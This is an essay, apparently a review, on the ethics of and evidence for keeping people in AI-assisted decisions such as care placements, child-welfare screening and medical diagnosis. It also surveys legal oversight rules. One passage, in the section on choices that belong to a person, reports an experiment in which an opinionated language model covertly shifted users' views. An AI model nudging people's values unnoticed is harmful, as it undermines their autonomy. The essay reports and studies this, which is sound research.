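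DeVita's argument that moral knowledge comes from living among other people is partly a claim about competence. He considers the objection that a system trained on enough human judgments could do without such knowledge by imitating people's choices, and makes four replies:

- People sometimes rightly depart from their own earlier pattern.
- What most people in a data set judge to be right may still be wrong.
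- People disagree about how much each consideration should count, for example whether a kidney should go to the healthiest patient or the one who has waited longest.
- People choose differently when they know that their choices will train an AI system.

The last reply describes a real fault in the data. The other three also apply to people. A hospital committee has to decide how to weigh waiting time against health, and its members' long experience of living among other people does not make them agree.

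Anna may know her mother's wishes less well than she thinks. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and relatives or other representatives tried to predict their answers. The representatives were right 68% of the time.

DeVita could fairly reply that predicting what Ruth wants is different from knowing what Anna owes her, such as telling her the truth and not arranging the move behind her back. An AI adviser can state those duties too, but it cannot fulfil them for Anna because they are hers, so the argument is no longer about who judges better.

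*AI on the path to good decisions* accuses critics like DeVita of assuming human superiority. It also argues that AI systems express collective human intelligence and ethics, because their developers train them on human decisions. This is a good answer to Weizenbaum's charge that a computer's grounds for a decision must be alien to us. It is less reassuring for someone like Ruth, because those human decisions reflect prejudices about old age as well as wisdom. Even so, anyone who defends human judgment as more competent has to compare AI with real families and officials.

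### Answerability and dignity

A second reason for people to keep a step is answerability, which means that someone can be asked to justify the decision and be held accountable for it. Moor imagines a company announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only identified the employees who joined last. The managers chose the layoff and the rule, and the announcement hides this. Moor says that computers cause the results of their decisions but bear no moral or legal responsibility for them, so people must keep asking how competent a system is and why it is better to use it.

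*AI on the path to good decisions* argues that this approach is out of date because such accountability depends on a boundary between human and AI contributions, which are now too mixed for anyone to draw one. It proposes one set of standards for human and non-human agents. The contributions are mixed, but people can still assign responsibility. A newspaper editor is responsible for an article even if she cannot say which of her staff wrote each sentence.

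A wrong assessment harms Ruth equally whoever made it, so common standards make sense for the quality of decisions, but less so for what should happen afterwards. If a council wrongly refuses to pay for her care, engineers can correct the software, but Ruth also needs somebody who can reverse the refusal and has a duty to compensate her. An organisation can do this, so answerability doesn't require a person to carry out every step, but it does require that someone understood the decision well enough to defend it and had a real chance to stop it. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that people who supervise automated systems may become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for something they only partly control.

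Susienka's main argument concerns decisions that turn out to be correct. She has in mind cases such as a judge passing sentence or a doctor choosing a treatment, where the decider already has duties to the person concerned. The argument has four steps:

1. Such deciders owe the person recognition respect, the respect due to anyone simply for being a human moral agent.
2. To show this respect, a moral agent must bear the weight of the decision, which means endorsing it for this person, with an awareness of what it will do to her life.
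3. An AI system cannot do this, because it lacks self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that people share.
4. Handing the decision to an AI system therefore degrades the person's dignity, even if human experts would have reached the same conclusion.

She adds that handing over decisions degrades the people who do it. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, she argues that citizens who stop making hard decisions lose their sense of responsibility for their society and stop asking whether the rules they apply are good ones.

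The second step sets a standard that many human decisions fail. An official who has forty files to clear by Friday may sign a refusal without thinking about Ruth. Susienka can say that the official wrongs Ruth too, which seems true, but then a human signature doesn't guarantee respect. Susienka also objects that AI judges people by statistics about others, and writes that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". This claim is too strong, because Ruth's doctor also relies on what happened to other patients, and Ruth would want to know if nine in ten people like her fell again within a year.

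Respecting applicants by keeping human officials may also harm some of them. Suppose that among 100 applicants who need care, officials wrongly refuse 12 and a program wrongly refuses 6. If the council keeps the officials, all 100 get a human decision, but six more go without care than if it used the program. If the program improves and wrongly refuses only 2, the difference rises to ten. A better program does not refute the dignity argument, but it means that acting on the argument harms more of the people it is meant to respect.

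Susienka accepts that such compromises may sometimes be right, and that someone who has suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge. She wants a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and leaves the public to work out which. Her argument permits more use of AI than its conclusion suggests, because it concerns endorsing a decision and telling the person about it. A program could therefore estimate Ruth's risk, as long as an official then made the judgment her own. Susienka doubts this would work in practice, because an official under pressure has little reason to disagree with the program.

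### Choices that belong to a person

Ruth may decide to stay at home even though everyone expects her to fall again and the AI adviser predicts it. If she understands the risk, she is entitled to take it. This third reason for leaving the decision to her does not weaken as predictions improve, because it does not depend on her choosing well. It is especially strong when a move may change what she values, since a forecast cannot determine whether she should choose by her current values or by those she would have after moving.

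This reason for keeping a decision applies only to the person whose life it is, so Anna cannot use it to insist on her own view, and neither can a doctor or a judge. If Ruth develops dementia and can no longer decide, the aim becomes working out what she would have wanted, and the same reason may then support using AI. Suppose a system that had read Ruth's letters could predict her wishes correctly 80% of the time, while Anna's guesses were as accurate as those in the studies Shalowitz reviewed. Anna would respect her mother more by consulting the system, though she would still have to decide how far to trust it.

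Moor applies a similar idea to society as a whole, concluding that computers should never decide people's basic goals and values, or the priorities among them, because there are no further values to check the result against. He thinks this rule excludes little, since people rarely change their basic values, but it seems to exclude more than he supposed. The care-home decision depends on whether safety or independence should come first, which is a question of priorities, and families, courts and councils face such questions every day.

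An adviser can also affect whether a choice is a person's own, even if she still makes it herself. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them help from a language model that favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it did not. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) discuss this experiment and argue that a person cannot endorse or reject a change in her values if she does not know it has happened. The experiment covered a single writing task, so we can only guess whether such shifts build up over years. Ruth would still have good reason to ask who made her adviser and whether they also run care homes.

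### Evidence on skill loss

The fourth reason is that people lose a skill when they stop using it. The most discussed study looked at colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths.

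| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system arrived, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall in detection from 28.4% to 22.4% fits the idea that doctors had come to rely on the highlighting. But the study was observational, and after AI was introduced, detection was lower even in examinations that used it than it had been before. Loss of skill might partly explain that too, but so might a busier clinic or healthier patients. Three months is a short time for experts to lose skills built up over thousands of examinations, so they may have become less attentive rather than less able.

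Experiments give stronger evidence about people who are still learning. In research for the AI company Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with or without an AI assistant, using a programming library they did not know. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and had not finished the tasks reliably faster. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code. However, they chose how to use it, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

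Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of an AI chatbot with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Another group's chatbot gave hints designed by teachers and held back the answers. That group did 127% better in practice than the students without a chatbot, and about as well as them in the exam. Whether AI harms learning therefore depends partly on what the tool does for the learner.

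Evidence about thinking in general is weaker. Buijsman and colleagues cite Michael Gerlich's 2025 survey of 666 people, in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. Such a survey cannot show whether the tools weakened people's thinking or people who think less critically use them more.

Not every loss of skill matters. As Buijsman and colleagues note, calculators made people worse at mental arithmetic, but this is rarely a problem because calculators are very reliable and their serious errors are easy to spot. A perfectly reliable AI system might likewise make some skills unnecessary. But a system that fails rarely and without warning may be worse for skill than one that fails often, because people still need to catch its mistakes and get little practice at it. As AI systems improve, the case for people keeping decisions to preserve their skills can therefore grow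 stronger before it weakens.

### Preserving professional skill

Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people and AI systems separate tasks, so that people are not left correcting a machine's work. They cite a study in which consultants' problem-solving was 23% worse when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports. In a Swedish study of breast screening, by contrast, an AI system replaced one of the two radiologists who usually read each scan. The AI system and the remaining radiologist read the scans independently, and either reading could lead to further tests. Screening became more sensitive and more efficient, and the radiologist still practised the whole skill of reading a scan. But a hospital that needs one radiologist per scan instead of two has fewer scans on which to train new radiologists.

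The same approach could work for a social worker who assesses Ruth. The social worker could visit, write her own assessment, and only then open the program's. She would keep her skill, and she would know where to look again if the two assessments differed.

When people and AI have to share a task, as often happens in programming, Buijsman and colleagues suggest that people regularly practise without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand. They also want systems to warn users when a case looks unlike the training data, or when the system cannot take relevant information into account. For example, NarxCare, an American program that estimates whether a patient is misusing opioids, can count painkillers bought for a pet. If a note showed that a vet had written the prescription, the doctor would know to disregard the score. The warning would help only if she were free to act on it, and doctors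 who prescribe more than NarxCare advises may risk losing their licences.

Their last proposal is positive friction, a deliberate pause or question that makes users reflect before accepting a suggestion. For instance, before recommending a care home, an adviser could ask Anna what her mother has said she wants. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis similarly recommend that organisations adopt routines in which managers must challenge the system's output. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the warnings, the practice sessions or the friction work as intended with AI. Friction takes time, and an employer who bought the system to save time may be tempted to remove it.

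## What happens when people and AI systems decide together

If a social worker writes her own assessment of Ruth and the program then disagrees with it, she has to choose which one to act on. Organisations usually leave this choice to the person, expecting her to catch the program's mistakes. But she may also replace some of its correct answers with wrong ones.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. In 100 of the cases, people set its answer aside and decide for themselves. This changes the number of correct decisions by

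100 × (h − a)

where h is the share of those 100 cases that the people get right and a is the share that the system would have got right.

| | System right in the 100 | People right in the 100 | System right in the other 900 | Total right with people involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People step in where the system is weak | 60 | 75 | 840 | 915 |
| People step in where the system is strong | 85 | 60 | 815 | 875 |

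The system is equally accurate overall in both rows, but people gain 15 correct decisions in the first and lose 25 in the second. People only have to be better than the system in the cases they take over, even if they are no better overall, and that depends heavily on knowing which cases to take over.

These figures assume that people sometimes reach the system's answer after thinking the case through. If people instead always reverse the system's answer to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the two is right each time, so people improve the results only if they are right in more than 50 of the 100 cases.

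### Experiments on human-AI combinations

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The table gives the average effects as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A positive number means the combination did better.

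| Combination compared with | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in deciding tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creating tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where that was people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
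| The better of the two, where that was AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the better of the two working alone did better than both together. Deciding tasks asked people to choose from a fixed set of options, while creating tasks asked them to produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creating tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

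One set of experiments shows why it matters whether people or AI are more accurate alone. The AI system was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People were 55% accurate with the reviews, and people and AI together reached 69%, less than the AI alone. With the birds, people were 81% accurate and the combination reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If that is right, human oversight works best on tasks that people already do well without AI, and it will work less well as systems improve.

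That prediction is uncertain because the results varied a great deal and the experiments predate today's systems. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave advice and a person then made the final decision, so the pooled results are weak evidence about other ways of dividing the work. The experiments also left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone.

Medical trials since then have had similarly mixed results. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to plan patients' care in written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it, but no better than GPT-4 alone. This second comparison was imprecise, so the doctors may have added something that the trial was too small to detect.

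Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI system that read their notes in the background and warned them of possible mistakes. These clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the system. OpenAI, which supplied the model, helped run the study. Because the study did not test the AI alone, it cannot show whether clinicians with the system did better than the AI would have by itself.

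Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full descriptions. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, which was no better than a control group without them. Many had left out important symptoms or overlooked a correct suggestion in the reply.

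The models' 95% therefore depended on someone having already written down what mattered. When ordinary people had to do this themselves, most of the advantage disappeared. This supports the view that framing is a large part of a decision, although a model that asked better questions might recover much of what people leave out.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, listen to reports of possible child abuse or neglect. They recommend whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, they have had a risk score from a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

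*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the program works. It uses county records about everyone connected with a report, including their use of welfare services, criminal history and treatment for mental-health or drug problems. One statistical model estimates the chance that the county will later place the child outside the home, and another estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. The program turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

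The score summarises the records, but the child welfare screener has also heard the call. She knows what the caller saw, how recently, and how sure he sounded, and she can ring back to ask for more. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. The workers used details of a family's situation that the model lacked. They also felt pressure from their organisation over how they used the score, and knew that it predicted something different from what they were trying to decide. In the GroupLens blog post *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one worker objects that a prison term served ten years ago has no bearing on what is happening in the home today.

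After the launch, the county discovered that the program had been showing wrong scores. A fault in its database queries returned zeros for some facts, so it could miss parts of a family's history. Most of the errors were small, but they allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to compare what screeners did with correct and incorrect scores. The researchers excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate.

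The screeners treated reports with the same displayed score differently, so they were not following the display blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Among the families they visited, investigators opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. Families with the highest correct placement scores were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

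Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. When the program wrongly displayed a placement score of 18 or more, they still sent 57% of the reports for investigation, compared with 66% of all reports displaying a score that high. Some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons. The study also treats the corrected score as the standard, though it is only an estimate of what would happen to a child.

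The case is good evidence for the embedded thesis, because the screeners' judgement depended on the phone call, the county's database and their colleagues. But it is weaker evidence that people have knowledge no machine could use. The program had misread facts that the screeners could look up in the database, and a program without the fault would have read them correctly. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who have always had a score would be as ready to check the records.

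### What the tool would have done by itself

Later research compared the screeners' decisions with an imaginary policy of investigating every family that the tool labelled high-risk. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, reported these shares of children whose families would face an investigation:

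| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

Workers with the tool kept the racial gap much smaller than it would have been had the tool decided alone, but hardly smaller than it was before the tool arrived. Letting the tool decide alone would also have meant investigating 58% of all children, more than the workers investigated in either group. A different cut-off would have changed the gap that the tool alone produced.

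The accuracy comparison was less stable. In the original analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children and workers using the tool for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool scored 48.4% and the workers 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. The measure is doubtful too, because an investigation can itself lead the county to remove a child, making a prediction of removal look correct. It also rates workers on how well they predicted the tool's target outcomes, which they were not trying to predict.

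### Two trials in Colorado

A randomised trial in Colorado avoided some of these problems by using hospital records to measure harm to children. The trial, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), included 4,681 children over 17 months. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, a supervisor could look up a score from 1 to 20 after the team had heard the allegation read aloud.

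The tool's designers could not include the new allegation in the score because the county did not upload its text to the state's servers. A child with no history could therefore have a low score even though the caller described sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. The allegation is like the broken leg in Meehl's example because it is decisive, easy to recognise and missing from the formula.

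Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined measure of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The teams chose better among the reports, without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that a summary of the family's past let them pay more attention to the present allegation and to what had changed.

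This is the strongest evidence so far that people and a predictive tool can do better together in a consequential decision, but it comes from a single trial whose main result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool would have done better than the tool alone, but this depends on assumptions about decisions that were never made.

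A related tool in Douglas County, also in Colorado, seems to have made less difference. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports, some of which came with a score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but tended to discount the rest. When a score conflicted with their own view, they often said that the tool gave too much weight to the past or lacked context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which workers changed a decision because of a high score.

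The workers may often have been right about the tool's limits, but a worker who was wrong could give the same explanation. Counting changed decisions may also understate a score's influence. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the score seems to have worked by shifting the team's discussion towards other facts, which could happen without anyone saying they had changed their mind.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system despite having information that it is wrong. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, like a pilot who stops checking the instruments when no alarm sounds. In a commission error, the person acts on a false alarm, like a doctor who orders an unnecessary biopsy. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a system after seeing it make a mistake,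 even where it is more accurate than they are.

Telling people about automation bias doesn't reliably prevent it. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They could all consult a language model's recommendations for six written cases. For half the doctors, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, while the others scored 85%. The trial was small and the cases were artificial, but the doctors knew the risk and were free to reject the advice.

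Buijsman and colleagues argue that the difficulty lies partly in the systems. A radiologist can see when a patient has breathed during an MRI scan and knows the image will be unreliable, but a wrong answer from an AI system usually looks just like a right one. Even a stated confidence may not help, since a system can report high confidence in an answer that is badly wrong. Without a sign of trouble, the user has no particular reason to rely on one answer and check another.

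Allegheny's screeners had a second source of information that did not pass through the system, something the doctors and radiologists' assistants often lack. A worker who sees only the output has to judge it by whether it sounds plausible. Plausibility is a poor test of a language model's recommendations, because a mistaken one can sound as reasonable as a correct one.

### Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules

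The legal and policy scholar Ben Green studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, because they fail to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and often make decisions worse by overriding it. He also argues that the policies make poor algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer a complaint about a biased or inaccurate system by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. The agency then has less reason to fix the system, and the official takes the blame.

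Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision at all, and show by experiment that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the evidence before the agency could go ahead.

The first part of the argument is too strong as a general rule, since the screeners in Allegheny and the teams in Colorado did correct or improve on a score. But the Colorado result supports his proposal, because nobody could have known without a trial that those teams would use the tool well. The second part is harder to test, because we would need to know whether agencies would have repaired or abandoned their systems if the law had not allowed them to rely on a human reviewer.

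### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

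A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The United Kingdom has since loosened its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention.

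Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select staff or authorities use to decide who receives benefits. Designers of these systems must make it possible for the overseer to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

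These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

California's approach is narrower. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the state's first No Robo Bosses Act in October 2025. The 2026 version repeats the vetoed bill's central ban on employers relying solely on an AI system to fire someone.

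| Duty | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| A person must be able to intervene (GDPR) | Helps if she knows something relevant that the system does not, and may otherwise lower accuracy |
| The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits (AI Act) | Hard to meet in individual cases, because wrong answers rarely look different from right ones |
| The overseer must be able to stay aware of automation bias (AI Act) | Awareness was not enough for the trained doctors in Pakistan |
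| The overseer must be able to disregard the output (AI Act) | Allegheny's screeners did this fairly well when they had the call and the records |
| An employer may not fire someone on AI output alone (California) | Depends on what else the manager looks at |

The laws focus on the person's power to overrule the system. The evidence suggests that people also need information independent of the system, time to use it, and a way to learn how their past overrides turned out. A manager who can hear a worker's explanation, talk to her colleagues and check her earlier record may notice that her productivity score fell because she was training a new employee. A manager who sees only the score has no way to notice this, so his approval gives her very little protection.

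The evidence on accuracy doesn't settle whether such laws are justified. A worker may be entitled to an explanation from someone accountable for her dismissal even if human review prevents few mistakes. But if lawmakers claim that a law will make automated decisions safer, they need evidence that its form of oversight does so.

### Involving people before there is an answer

Designers decide what a score should measure before an overseer sees it, and overriding the score doesn't change that choice. In Allegheny, the designers chose to predict whether the county would remove a child or receive another report. A different team might have tried to predict which families would benefit from help.

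Ji makes a similar criticism of research on oversight. Most of it examines whether the judge, doctor or caseworker uses the system well, and neglects whether the person they are judging can question how the system describes her. Even methods that help people challenge a result usually take the system's aim for granted. For example, a bank's program may show a rejected applicant how much more she would have to earn to get a loan, but it doesn't let her argue that the bank should have considered her record of paying rent.

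Bringing people in earlier can change what designers build. Kawakami and colleagues describe workshops that Naja Holten Møller and colleagues held with data scientists and caseworkers at a job-placement service. The data scientists wanted to predict who would be unemployed for a long time, but the caseworkers wanted fundamentally different kinds of support. Designers can learn from such workshops that a planned tool addresses the wrong problem, but the workshops don't show that the tool people ask for would lead to better decisions.

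Comes (2026), in *Sensemaking AI*, proposes designing AI to support sensemaking while a decision is under way. She takes the term from the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who used it for the way people jointly interpret a confusing situation and revise their view as they act. Weick's concept resembles the enactive idea of sense-making, but it concerns groups of people and does not depend on a theory of what keeps an organism alive. Comes argues that people's goals often change as they come to understand a crisis, whereas an optimising system needs a goal from the start.

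During a flood, for instance, a relief team might ask an AI system for the fastest way to deliver bottled water. Local people might tell the team that they have water but no way to keep insulin cold. The team would then no longer need the delivery route, even if the AI system had correctly found the fastest one.

Comes wants systems that keep several interpretations of a situation open, give everyone in a changing network of people and AI some control, and help them discuss the values at stake. She reviewed 101 articles on human-centred AI and concluded that the field often neglects time pressure, moral dilemmas and shifting groups. These gaps are reasons to try her approach, but she has not tested it. Keeping interpretations open could also do harm in an emergency if it delays the team's first useful action.

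A few experiments have tested parts of such designs. In three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, researchers assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. The combinations did slightly better than the better of the two alone, with an average effect of +0.22, but the difference was far from statistically significant. The trial by Grimon and Mills offers a hint about groups, because the tool reduced disparities between children more when larger teams used it. But team sizes were not random, so the larger teams may have differed in other ways.

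The largest test of AI in group deliberation is Google DeepMind's trial of its Habermas Machine with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024). Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted a statement that it predicted the group would endorse, then revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. Because the researchers chose the questions beforehand, participants could change the wording of an answer but not what the group discussed.
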